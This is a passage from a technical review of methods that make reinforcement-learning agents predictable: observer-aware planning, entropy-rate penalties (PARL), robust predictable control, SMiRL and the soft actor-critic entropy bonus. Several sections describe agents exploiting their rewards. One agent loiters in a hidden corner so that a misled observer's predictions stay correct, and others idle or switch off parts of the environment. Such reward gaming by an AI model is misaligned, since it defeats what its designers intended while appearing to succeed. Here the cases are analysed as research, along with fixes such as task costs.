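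With these numbers the robot would accept a corridor of up to 127 steps to avoid five steps in a room. The length it accepts depends on how rational the observer thinks it is. In the researchers' mazes the temperature is 0.1 and each move carries a penalty of 0.04. A step backwards therefore loses only 0.08, and the softmax formula gives the move forward in a corridor a probability of 0.69 and each good move in a room 0.35. With these settings the robot would accept only about ten steps of corridor. If the observer thinks the robot is more rational, she finds corridors easier to predict but remains unsure about rooms, so the robot makes longer detours.

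It is also odd for the observer to draw her guesses at random, since she would do better to guess the most likely action every time. If the robot goes left with probability 0.9, she is right 90% of the time if she always guesses left, but only 82% of the time if she guesses left nine times in ten. In 2024, Lepers and colleagues replaced the four rewards with a single one based on the better strategy. The observer guesses the most likely action, choosing at random among ties, and the agent's reward is minus the probability that she is wrong. She now expects only optimal actions, so the temperature no longer matters. The agent's reward is 0 for a step in the corridor and −0.5 for a step in the room, so without discounting it prefers the corridor however long it is.

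### Mazes and fires

The 2023 mazes are grids of corridors and empty rooms. With the fourth reward, the agent took a long, narrow corridor instead of a shorter route through a room. In a maze with two goals, it preferred a longer passage one cell wide to a shorter one two cells wide. In a third maze, it had to cross both a room and a corridor but could choose the order. With discounting, it took the corridor first, so that the wrong guesses came later and counted for less. This doesn't help the observer much, since it only delays her wrong guesses. In the 2024 version, the preference disappears without discounting.

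Inside a room the agent often heads for a wall and follows it. The empty room from earlier in the report, with five moves across and five down, shows why. Two moves are optimal at every step until the agent reaches one of the two walls that meet at the exit, and after that only one is. Suppose the observer always predicts an optimal move and picks one at random when there are two. If the agent walks straight to one of these walls, she has to guess five times and makes 2.5 errors on average. If it zigzags down the diagonal, it reaches a wall only after nine moves, and she averages 4.5 errors. If it chooses at random whenever two moves are optimal, she averages 3.8. All three routes take ten steps, so in an empty room the agent can be more predictable without taking a longer route.

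The modelled observer's forecast depends only on the robot's position, so she counts all five steps towards the wall as ties. A person, by contrast, would probably expect a robot that has taken three steps straight ahead to take a fourth.

In 2024 the researchers compared the new reward with the random and fixed-order agents described earlier, which always take shortest paths. In their largest maze, which has many small rooms, the modelled observer makes 10.5 errors with the random agent, 10.3 with the fixed-order agent and 2.7 with the predictable one. The predictable agent takes 86 steps there, and the other two take 84. The gains are smaller in the other mazes. In five of the seven mazes, the observer makes between 0.1 and 0.5 fewer errors with the predictable agent than with the fixed-order one. Planning for the observer seems to help mainly when the agent can choose which rooms to avoid.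 If every route crosses the same room, the agent can do little more than follow a wall, which a fixed order of preference already makes it do.

Another maze shows how predicting actions differs from predicting states. It has two corridors that take the same time on average, but one contains slippery cells. An observer who predicts actions finds both corridors equally easy, since she knows that the robot will try to go forward in either, but an observer who predicts states can't tell whether it will move one cell or two on the slippery cells. The agent that plans for the second observer goes against her prediction at the start to reach the corridor without slippery cells, accepting one likely error to avoid several later.

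A real person might not see it that way. Lepers and colleagues (2023) did not test human observers, but they suggest that people might stop trusting an agent whose behaviour is temporarily unpredictable. If so, an early surprise could do more harm than the single error counted in the formula.

The other test problem has no end. A firefighting agent repeatedly fills its tank at a water source and empties it on a fire that never goes out. The observer expects the agent to earn a reward for each delivery, but it is rewarded only for being predictable, so it delivers water because she expects it to. With the confidence reward, however, it circles through places where she is confident in her predictions instead of delivering water.

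With the fourth reward, the agent completes the task, though not always efficiently. It takes a corridor between source and fire rather than an open room. In a room with two fires and two sources, it walks along the walls, or first lines up with the fire in the middle so that only one shortest path remains. In a grid that is half room and half corridor, it chooses the fire and water source that are easy to predict, even when others are closer, which would be a poor choice in a real fire.

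### An observer who sees only some of the cells

In all these problems the observer sees the agent's position before each prediction. In 2025, Lepers and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their partially observed version, the PO-OAMDP, the observer can't see the agent in some cells, but the agent always knows what the observer has seen.

She now has to work out where the agent might be before she can predict what it will do. At each step she takes her belief about its position and moves it forward, using the softmax policy and the transition probabilities. Then she adjusts the result to fit what she saw. Seeing nothing is also evidence. In one small maze the agent stays out of a visible cell that it would probably have entered on the way to the middle goal, and its absence lowers her belief in that goal. If b(s) is now her belief that the agent is in cell s, her forecast of the next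 action is an average over all the cells it might be in:

β(a) = Σ_s b(s) π_obs(a|s)

This makes the problem depend on history again, because the observer's belief about the agent's position depends on everything she has seen. The agent has to plan over pairs of its own state and her belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Lepers and colleagues use heuristic search value iteration, which keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the value of each pair it visits. It explores where the two estimates are far apart, and stops when they are nearly equal at the starting point or after an hour.

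For predictability they used a maze of mostly hidden corridors with an empty room. The observer can see three cells, one of which is the goal. The table gives the average value over 1,000 simulated trips, with a discount factor of 0.99:

| Agent's policy | Observer predicts actions | Observer predicts states |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the observer | −1.61 | −2.46 |
| Ordinary optimal policy | −3.41 | −8.40 |
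| Softmax policy | −6.30 | −10.99 |

Apart from the discounting, the state figures are minus the expected number of wrong predictions. The action figures also include a small penalty for the task itself, between 0.13 and 0.16. Without it, they come to about 1.5, 3.3 and 6.1 errors. States are probably harder to predict here because the right action is the same in every cell along a straight corridor, so the observer can predict "up" without knowing exactly where the robot is, but she needs its position to predict its next cell.

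The observer in these trials is the same simulated observer the agent planned for, so if the search worked, the agent had to score at least about as well as the others. The figures show that the gap is large, but they are not evidence that a person would make fewer mistakes.

The agent that plans for action predictions passes through a visible cell early on, so the observer can see which way it is going, and then still has to cross the empty room. The agent that plans for state predictions takes nearly the same route but steps back once into the cell it has just left. The observer's softmax model allows for occasional wrong moves, so her belief about the agent's position can fall behind, and the agent goes back to where she thinks it is. Judging by the task cost, its trip takes about 18 moves instead of 14. Someone watching the whole maze would presumably find the step back hard to explain.

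Random gaps in what the observer sees also change the agent's route. In a test of legibility, the agent takes the shorter path to its goal if the observer always sees it in the visible cells. If the observer sees it there only half the time, the agent takes a longer path with more visible cells, which gives the observer more chances to see it without the agent having to wait.

### The agent that never arrives

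At first, the action-predicting agent in the 2025 maze did not reach its goal. It went to a hidden corner and kept choosing "down", which left it in the same place. The observer mistakenly thought it was most probably in another part of the maze, where "down" was the best move, so she predicted "down" every time. Because her predictions were correct, the agent incurred no penalty.

By assumption, the observer can always tell when the robot reaches the goal, so she knows that it has not yet arrived. But a softmax policy allows any number of wrong moves, so she can presumably always attribute the delay to chance.

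The agent could not have done this if the observer had seen where it was. If it stayed forever in one part of a fully visible maze, the optimal move in at least one of the cells it kept visiting would lead out, and the agent would have to do something else. Her prediction for that cell would be wrong, or at least might be wrong, again and again, and the errors would add up without limit. This argument fails when the agent's position is hidden, because the action she predicts may be the right one for a different cell.

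The repair is to add a cost for the task to the agent's reward:

R′ = R_pred + λ R_task, with λ > 0

Here R_pred rewards correct predictions, and R_task penalises each step before the goal. With R_task added, the agent passes through the early visible cell and goes on to its goal. The problem did not arise in a smaller maze without the empty room, because once the observer had seen the agent there, its remaining route was fairly clear, and the agent lost little by reaching the goal.

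According to a short paper by Lepers and colleagues, an agent without discounting always reaches the goal if every step before it carries a penalty of at least some fixed size. Without that minimum, a penalty at every step may not be enough, because penalties of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 1, however long the agent waits. With discounting, the size of the task penalty matters too. In the 2025 maze each move carries a penalty of 0.01, which at a discount factor of 0.99 totals only 1 for an agent that wanders for ever, less than the 1.61 it loses by going to the goal. The repair worked there because each push against a wall carries a penalty of 1. If the agent had found an equally predictable loop that avoided the walls, it might have been better off staying in it.

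Predicting states can fail even when the observer sees everything. For example, a robot outside a door that sticks can either push or wait. Each push has a 0.3 probability of opening the door, and the robot goes in if it opens. The observer expects the robot to push, so she thinks it will still be outside at the next step with probability 0.7, and she predicts that. She will be wrong once if the robot keeps pushing, when it gets in, but never if it waits forever, so a robot that minimises her errors will stay outside.

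The 2023 paper claimed that state prediction was well posed, meaning that the best policy always reaches the goal when there is no discounting. The first version of the 2024 paper repeated this claim for an observer who bets. A later revision, by Lepers and colleagues, corrected it with a two-state counterexample, although the revision's conclusion still repeats the old claim. The 2025 paper adopts the correction. The 2023 result still looks sound for its original reward, because a softmax observer always gives some probability to the robot getting in. "Still outside" therefore never has probability 1, and the robot loses some reward with each step it waits. The error arose from the change to betting, which treats a forecast of 0.7 as if it were certain.

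Agents can exploit other rewards based on an observer's belief in similar ways. Miura and Zilberstein note that an agent rewarded for hiding its goal can earn its reward by doing nothing. In another of their examples, a robot shows that it can handle an awkwardly shaped block by picking it up, and if the reward depends on nothing else, it can keep picking the block up indefinitely. The legible agent that steps in and out of view several times before heading for its goal is a milder case. It has a long hidden route ahead, and each appearance reduces the penalty it will receive along the way. When Lepers and colleagues moved the goal closer to the visible cells, the agent went straight to it.

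A task cost discourages all of these, but someone has to choose its weight, λ. If λ is too small, the agent may still idle. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches the ordinary optimal policy, which is hard to predict. As an alternative, Lepers and colleagues suggest minimising wrong predictions while keeping the original task's value above a set level. With a limit of ten steps, the robot leaving the building could still take the eight-step corridor, but not one of 127 steps.

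## Predictability as a low rate of entropy

The planners described so far all need a model of what the observer expects. Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), a method developed by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, needs no such model because it penalises the agent for a high entropy rate instead.

### Averaging the entropy of single steps

Suppose the delivery robot repeats its ten-step trip past the planter for ever, starting from the same place each time, and tosses a fair coin whenever it reaches the planter. Each trip adds one bit of uncertainty, so over many trips the average is 0.1 bits per step. This average is the entropy rate:

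h(π) = lim (1/n) H(X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ) as n → ∞

Here Xₜ is the state at step t, and H is the entropy of the whole sequence when the agent follows policy π. Calculating H by listing every possible sequence is infeasible, but two facts make the calculation manageable. First, the entropy of a sequence equals the entropy of its first state plus the entropy of each later state given all the states before it. Second, by the Markov property, if the policy depends only on the current state, then once that state is known, earlier states give no further information about the next one.

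The rate therefore depends only on single steps. Jarne Ornia and colleagues write x for the current state, u for the action and y for the next state. The agent moves from x to y with probability P_π(x, y) = Σ_u π(u|x) T(x, u, y), and the uncertainty about where it goes from x is the local entropy:

l_π(x) = −Σ_y P_π(x, y) log P_π(x, y)

If μ_π(x) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state x, the rate is the average of the local entropies:

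h(π) = Σ_x μ_π(x) l_π(x)

The robot's local entropy is one bit at the planter and zero everywhere else. The robot spends a tenth of its time at the planter, so its average local entropy is again 0.1 bits.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that under every policy the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and does not settle into a fixed cycle. A robot that goes left on every trip breaks this assumption, even though the method is meant to encourage such behaviour. The violation matters little, because the robot's average entropy per step still exists and is zero.

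### Replacing a cost that depends on the policy

The formula for the rate has the same form as the average cost in an ordinary Markov decision process, with l_π(x) as the cost of a step from x. But an ordinary cost depends only on the state and the action taken, while local entropy depends on what else the agent might have done in that state. A robot that always goes left at the planter has a local entropy of zero there, and so does one that always goes right. If zero were the cost of each action, tossing a coin between them would also cost zero on average, but the coin toss has a local entropy of one bit. For the same reason, the robot can't observe its local entropy on a single trip.

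PARL therefore uses a substitute, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the surrogate:

s(x, u) = −Σ_y T(x, u, y) log T(x, u, y)

This is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known, and it depends only on the environment. It is one bit for driving ahead on a slippery cell, where the robot may move one cell or two. On dry pavement it is zero, whichever way the robot turns. Write h_s(π) for its average over time. The proof that the surrogate can stand in for the true rate has four steps:

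1. In any state, the average surrogate over the policy's actions is at most the local entropy. Learning which action the agent took can't, on average, make its next state harder to predict.
2. Averaging over the time spent in each state gives h_s(π) ≤ h(π) for every policy π.
3. If a policy is deterministic, anyone who knows the policy and the state already knows the action, so h_s and h are equal.
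4. The surrogate is an ordinary cost, so by a standard theorem some deterministic policy d has the lowest possible average surrogate.

For every policy π it follows that

h(d) = h_s(d) ≤ h_s(π) ≤ h(π)

so d also has the lowest true entropy rate.

The theorem requires d to be deterministic. On dry pavement, choosing by coin toss at the planter gives a surrogate rate of zero, the lowest possible, but a true rate of 0.1 bits per step. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no other aim. If the task reward is averaged over time too, the same chain of inequalities covers the combined objective, because R − ks is then an ordinary reward. PARL's main objective discounts the task reward but not the entropy, so the result doesn't automatically extend to it.

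Randomising can never lower the minimum entropy rate, but it can lower a different kind of entropy. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies uncertainty about where the agent is at a given moment, instead of where it will go from a known state. In one example, the agent chooses between two actions. Its entropy peaks at ln 5, or 1.61 nats, under either action, but the peak comes one step later under one of them. If the agent tosses a coin between the actions, the peak falls to 1.50 nats because the two peaks come at different times.

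### How the agent learns

PARL looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ] − k h(π)

where k > 0 sets how much reward the agent should give up for a lower rate. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to learn a model of them as it goes. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Act for a while with the current policy and store what happened.
2. Train a neural network on the stored data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
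3. Give each transition a surrogate entropy, based on how far the network's prediction was from the actual next state.
4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises reward minus k times the average surrogate.

The agent also learns to estimate how much more or less entropy than average will follow from each state, so it can accept a high-entropy step that leads to lower entropy later. For most of their tests, Jarne Ornia and colleagues built this on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

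They prove that a small error in the learned model causes only a small error in the rate. With 100 states, for example, the error in the rate is at most about 0.1 nats if no event's probability is off by more than 0.01. But this result is for a finite set of states, and most of their simulated robots have continuous positions and speeds. For these robots, they assume that the prediction errors follow a bell curve. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its variance, so they measure the rate as the average logarithm of the squared prediction error.

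This kind of entropy can be negative, and it depends on the units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would add 9.2 to every rate, so the rates are mainly useful for comparisons within a task. A bell curve also fits two separate outcomes badly. If gusts push the robot a metre to the left or right with equal probability, the network's best prediction is the middle, where the robot never ends up. If the gusts push it only 10 cm, the measured entropy falls by 4.6, although there are still two equally likely outcomes. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve is a strong assumption.

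In training they used the variance itself instead of its logarithm, which becomes hugely negative when a transition is almost certain. They argue that lowering one lowers the other, which is true of a single transition but not always of an average. A route with variances of 0.01 and 1 has a lower average logarithm than one with variances of 0.2 and 0.2, but its average variance is more than twice as high. The theorem about the surrogate therefore doesn't strictly apply to the agents they trained.

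### Wet floors, moving obstacles and traffic

PARL does well on two small grid tasks. In one, a robot has to reach a green square without falling into lava. Much of the floor is slippery, and a robot on the slippery part has a 0.35 probability of turning to face a random direction. A dry path leads round the edge. Agents trained with PPO alone did not learn to avoid the slippery part, but PARL agents consistently took the dry path and repeated the same trajectory.

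In the other task, obstacles move between the robot and its goal, and a switch near the start stops them. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, or 0.95 if the robot has used the switch. PARL agents consistently switched the obstacles off and then drove to the goal. The obstacles' positions are part of the state, so their movements count towards the entropy rate. Stopping them also makes the robot's path easier to forecast, because it has nothing to dodge. But the entropy rate would give a PARL agent the same reason to switch off a fountain nowhere near its path, as long as the fountain was part of its state.

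Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested simulated driving among other cars, on a highway and at a roundabout. The driver earns a reward for keeping to a desired speed and incurs a penalty for collisions. DQN (deep Q-network) is another standard learning algorithm.

| Agent | Highway reward | Highway speed | Highway entropy rate | Roundabout reward | Roundabout speed | Roundabout entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
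| DQN | 17.5 | 6.51 | −0.37 | 22.5 | 3.09 | −0.55 |
| PPO | 18.9 | 5.62 | −0.88 | 29.3 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| PARL, k = 0.1 | 21.1 | 5.11 | −1.43 | 28.9 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| PARL, k = 0.5 | 21.0 | 5.06 | −1.51 | 18.0 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| PARL, k = 1 | 20.9 | 5.05 | −1.51 | 16.8 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

On the highway, PARL agents slow down and stop overtaking, which would probably make them easier for other drivers to predict too. They receive less reward per step than PPO agents (about 0.71 against 0.77 at k = 0.5), but their episodes last longer, so their total reward is higher.

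The results were different in the roundabout, where k = 0.1 changed almost nothing, but with k = 0.5 the agent drove faster and lost more than a third of its reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of complexity, so the agent crosses it as quickly as it can. Its episodes also shortened from 33 steps to 23, and its reward per step fell from 0.89 to 0.77. More collisions would produce this pattern, but the published results don't list collisions, so it is hard to be sure. Even if the car never crashed, other drivers might not find it more predictable when it rushes through.

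### The price in reward

The clearest evidence of what agents give up to be predictable comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to walk or run by controlling the joints of a simple body. Walker has two legs, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah runs in two dimensions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained ten agents for each setting and ran each agent 50 times. In the results below, the trained agents always took their policy's average action instead of sampling one.

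| Agent | Walker reward | Walker rate | Ant reward | Ant rate | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| PARL, k = 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| PARL, k = 0.1 | 2,279 | −0.20 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
| PARL, k = 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| PARL, k = 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

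At k = 0.5, Walker loses 61% of its reward. Its rate falls by 2.72, so the network's typical prediction error shrinks to about a quarter of its former size. Ant's typical error shrinks to about a thirtieth. Agents seem able to become a little more predictable with almost no loss of reward, since at k = 0.05 the rates fall and the rewards hardly change. The small increases in reward are weak evidence of improvement, because the standard deviations are above 1,000.

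Ant may have become so predictable by hardly moving. The standard Ant task gives one point for every step the body stays upright, and at k = 0.5 the average run lasted 986 steps, so most of the 1,218 points could have come from staying upright. This fits the plots, in which the agent's trajectories occupy a tiny region of the possible states. HalfCheetah gets no points for staying upright and has to run to score, which may be why its reward holds up so much better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in their first preprint, *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* (2023), suggest another reason, which is that ordinary training often produces needlessly complicated movements in these tasks, so penalising complexity can raise reward as well.

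*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an objective that gives an agent less reason to stand still. Total correlation is the sum of the entropies of the individual states and actions minus the entropy of the whole sequence, so it is high when each part of a trajectory is very informative about the others. A steady gait can score well because one stride helps to predict the next. Standing perfectly still scores zero because each state and action has zero entropy.

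### The randomness that PARL leaves out

The surrogate measures noise in the environment, so it can't detect a coin toss inside the robot. Suppose that one side of the planter may have a single slippery cell. The entropy added over a whole trip is then:

| Robot's behaviour at the planter | True entropy per trip (bits) | Surrogate per trip (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the dry side | 0 | 0 |
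| Always takes the slippery side | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin, both sides dry | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin, one side slippery | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Under PARL, the robot would learn to avoid the slippery side. If both sides are dry, PARL gives it no reason to stop tossing the coin, which was the pedestrian's original problem. The gap between the true entropy and the surrogate is the amount of information the robot's next position gives about its choice. This is one bit at the planter and zero when the robot tosses a coin to choose between two walls in a corner.

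Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that in a fully deterministic environment every policy has a surrogate rate of zero. They regard this as acceptable, partly because it doesn't directly discourage exploration. The theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy minimises both rates, but the learning algorithm can still stop at a random policy that minimises only the surrogate.

Another method, from *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025), trains a model to predict the agent's actions and penalises the number of bits needed to describe those actions once the agent's states are known. If the model has to predict each action without being given the state that follows, a coin toss at the planter adds one bit to that number. In simulated locomotion, this method produced more cyclical and consistent movements.

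Entropy can also be estimated from records of what agents have done, and the estimate then includes the agents' own randomness as well as randomness from other sources. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this for software agents, without trying to change their behaviour. For SWE-agent, a system in which a language model fixes bugs in code, the type of the next action has an entropy of 2.16 bits. This falls to 1.06 bits given the previous action, to 0.80 given the last two and to 0.79 given the last three. The estimates are imperfect, because on a dataset of web tasks the figure rises from 0.74 to 0.79 when a second previous action is added, and true conditional entropy can't rise when more of the past is known.

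### Limiting what the agent needs to know

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit the amount of information that an agent takes from its surroundings. A car that keeps to its lane may receive millions of bits from its camera, but it needs only a few of them, about where it is in the lane. In robust predictable control (RPC), an encoder turns each state into an internal code, and the agent chooses its action from the code alone. A second network forecasts the next code from the current code and action. The agent's reward becomes

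R(x, u, y) + λ [log m(z′ | z, u) − log φ(z′ | y)]

where z and z′ are the current and next codes, m is the forecast, φ is the encoder and λ is the price of a bit. If the forecast already gives the next code the same probability as the encoder does after seeing the new state, the agent pays nothing. Otherwise it pays, on average, for the information that the forecast missed. It can save by forecasting better or by staying in situations that are easy to forecast. The algorithm adjusts λ so that the total stays below a set limit.

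In simulated driving, RPC agents with tight limits on information overtook fewer cars and left larger gaps. They used more information per observation when another car was within 15 metres, and avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. PARL's highway agent learned similar behaviour, although the two methods define predictability differently.

Eysenbach and colleagues value predictability mainly because it makes agents robust. When they withheld some observations, the RPC agent replaced them with its own forecasts and lost less reward than the alternatives. They also prove that an agent acting entirely on its forecasts loses at most R_max √(C/2) compared with one that sees everything, where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the limit on information for a whole episode. With positive rewards the loss can't exceed R_max, so the bound is informative only if C is below 2.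 Their agents often used at least 0.3 bits per observation, which adds up to more than that in all but very short episodes, so the evidence for robustness comes from the simulations.

RPC doesn't stop the robot from tossing a coin at the planter either. It penalises the robot for using information from its surroundings, and a robot that ignores them and chooses at random uses none. In one special case the penalty even favours randomness. If the code is the action itself, and the forecast gives all n actions equal probability, the average penalty is log n − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choice. The penalty is then zero for a uniformly random choice and log n for a deterministic one. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this special case of RPC is maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the standard method for rewarding random action choice.

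### Measured rates in a deterministic simulator

In a separate set of tests, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared RPC with a version of PARL built on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and also rewards the agent for random actions. The tests also included the algorithm DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, and the environment Hopper, in which the agent controls a one-legged body.

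| Agent | Ant reward | Ant rate | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah rate | Hopper reward | Hopper rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, k = 1 | 6,173 | −0.70 | 11,134 | −0.02 | 1,557 | −4.28 |
| PARL, k = 0.5 | 5,236 | −0.27 | 11,015 | 0.07 | 2,645 | −3.69 |
| RPC, 5 bits | 5,640 | 1.92 | 6,004 | 2.55 | 2,457 | 1.19 |
| RPC, 2 bits | 2,085 | 1.81 | 5,105 | 2.94 | 2,667 | 0.98 |
| DDPG | 1,371 | 4.14 | 10,830 | 3.84 | 1,080 | 0.89 |

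On Ant, the PARL agent with k = 1 earned more reward than the 5-bit RPC agent and had a much lower entropy rate. This result is better for PARL than the earlier ones, but it leaves unclear how much reward an agent gives up to be predictable, because the comparison doesn't include soft actor-critic without the entropy penalty. The comparison is also not entirely fair to RPC, which doesn't try to minimise the entropy rate. To make the prediction models comparable, Jarne Ornia and colleagues replaced RPC's encoder with one that leaves the state unchanged, so the agent couldn't learn a more compact code. They call the comparison merely qualitative.

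The DDPG results are more puzzling, because DDPG never chooses at random yet has the highest measured rate on both Ant and HalfCheetah. In their 2023 preprint, Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that these simulators are also deterministic, so a deterministic policy has a true entropy rate of exactly zero. The reported rate comes from the agent's learned model. A rate of 4.14 therefore indicates that the network predicted DDPG's movements badly, with a typical error about 11 times as large as for PARL at k = 1. DDPG's gait may be more erratic, or its network may have had less useful data to learn from, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

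In these tasks, PARL teaches the agent to move in ways that its own network can easily predict. According to the preprint, PARL would have no effect there if the model were perfect. PARL therefore does have a modelled observer, which is a network that sees the exact state of the body at every step and has trained on that agent's behaviour. A person may also find these movements easy to predict, but a bystander sees far less and has had much less practice.

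### Staying in familiar states

*SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already visited. The agent keeps an estimate p of how common each state has been in the current episode, and its reward for arriving in state y is log p(y). No other reward is necessary. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and a filling board looks less and less familiar, so the agent learns to clear rows. It reached near-perfect play without being rewarded for clearing rows or surviving. In the video game Doom it learned to dodge fireballs, and in a physics simulator a humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

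These environments suit the method because disruption comes whether or not the agent acts. In a static world the agent can minimise surprise by staying put, which is why Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games. Even in an unstable world, the agent may have to accept some surprise at first to reduce it later. In one maze, it can escape its pursuers only by searching for doors that move between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the safe room behind them, but SMiRL with a bonus for visiting new states did.

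SMiRL lowers the entropy of the states an agent visits, which is stricter than lowering its entropy rate. A robot that tours 100 cells in a fixed loop has an entropy rate of zero, because each cell determines the next. But it spends equal time in all 100 cells, so the entropy of its position is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. PARL would not penalise this robot, whereas SMiRL would push it to stay in fewer cells. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use a similar example with two states to explain why they chose the rate. The long-run entropy rate can never exceed the entropy of the states visited, so an agent that SMiRL confines to a few states is also predictable in PARL's sense. However, such confinement would not suit a delivery robot, which has to go to different addresses.

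Unlike PARL, SMiRL can penalise a coin toss at the planter if an episode covers many trips. The cells on the left become familiar to a robot that always goes left, and tossing a coin would lead it into less familiar ones. If each trip is its own episode, the estimate starts afresh every time. The robot passes the planter only once per episode, and neither side is more familiar than the other, so it can toss a new coin on every trip without penalty. Berseth and colleagues leave minimising surprise across episodes to future work.

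## Why reinforcement learning rewards randomness

A robot that always passes a planter on the left learns nothing about the right. If a crew widens the right-hand side, the robot will keep squeezing past on the left. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for random choices, which gives the robot a reason to try both sides. Advocates also argue that the bonus makes learning easier and prepares an agent for disturbances.

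### From predicting drivers to training agents

Rewarding randomness predates deep learning. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested simple reinforcement learners on finding inputs that maximise a function. One variant also maximised entropy, and it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Later researchers adopted the entropy bonus mainly to stop policies from becoming deterministic before the agent had tried enough alternatives.

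Maximum entropy also entered the field as a way to predict people. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) inferred drivers' destinations and routes from the first part of a trip. Its model follows the statistical principle of choosing the most uncertain distribution that matches the data. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extended this principle to decisions in which information arrives step by step. The entropy in these models describes the forecaster's uncertainty, so the drivers need not be choosing at random.

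*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) instead made entropy part of the agent's objective. Its algorithm, SAC, became a standard method for training simulated robots.

### The objective and its solution

SAC looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

The term H(π(·|sₜ)) is the entropy, in nats, of the policy's choice of action in state sₜ. The weight α sets how much reward each nat of entropy is worth, and α = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the aim as high return with as much randomness as possible among actions of similar value.

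In a single state, the agent has to choose probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

Let π*(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z be the softmax policy with temperature α, where Z is the sum of exp(Q(b)/α) over all actions b. Then Q(a) = α log π*(a) + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

α log Z − α D(π‖π*)

The agent can't change the first term. The second involves the KL divergence, which is zero only if π equals π*, so the softmax policy is the unique solution.

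The same argument applies in every state of a longer task if Q includes future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. SAC alternates between estimating these values for its current policy and moving the policy towards their softmax. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an exact version of this procedure converges to the best policy when the number of actions is finite. The practical version uses neural networks and draws continuous actions from a bell curve, so it only approximates the softmax.

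Suppose an agent can choose between two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9. An observer knows both values and α, and always bets on the better action:

| α | Probability of the better action | Entropy (bits) | Chance that ten bets in a row are right | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.2% | 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 4% | 0.973 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.0007 | 99.95% | 1.000 |

At α = 0.1 the agent gives up 0.027 of value on average and receives a bonus of 0.058.

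The two sides are exactly tied at the planter, so the bonus makes a fair coin toss the only optimal policy, however small α is. Even the version of PARL built on soft actor-critic should toss the coin if both sides are dry, because the bonus rewards randomness in the policy and PARL's penalty doesn't count it.

Only the size of the rewards relative to α matters. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC chose actions almost uniformly with small rewards, but with large rewards it became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions. Many later implementations adjust α automatically to keep the policy's entropy near a target. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers that target during training, so the policy becomes less random.

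If α is too large, the robot may never deliver anything. A uniform choice among four moves has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, the entropy bonus for wandering randomly around an open room exceeds the penalty once α is above 0.72.

### Wider exploration

An agent's early estimates are often wrong. If the action it values at 0.9 is really worth 1.2, an agent with α = 0.1 will soon find out, because it tries that action 27% of the time. It would try a third action with an estimated value of 0 only about once in 30,000 choices. This avoids wasting time on a bad action if the estimate is right, but leaves the agent almost no chance of correcting the estimate if it is wrong.

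SAC learned to control a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, a task on which the deterministic algorithm DDPG made no progress. Haarnoja and colleagues also tested a deterministic variant of SAC without the entropy bonus, and its results on the humanoid varied much more between runs. This suggests that the bonus stabilises training. It is only weak evidence about exploration, because the variant also differed in its source of exploration noise and some other details.

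The bonus for randomness doesn't direct the agent towards anything unfamiliar. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives the softmax solution and points out that the bonus only changes its temperature. If a robot has gone left a thousand times and right twice, the bonus gives it no extra reason to go right.

An agent also learns nothing from random actions if its actions don't affect what it observes. *Action-Space Entropy Regularization in Bayesian Markowitz* (2026) studies an investor who learns from market data that don't depend on the investor's position. Randomising the position therefore provides no information, and the added noise can increase losses as easily as reduce them.

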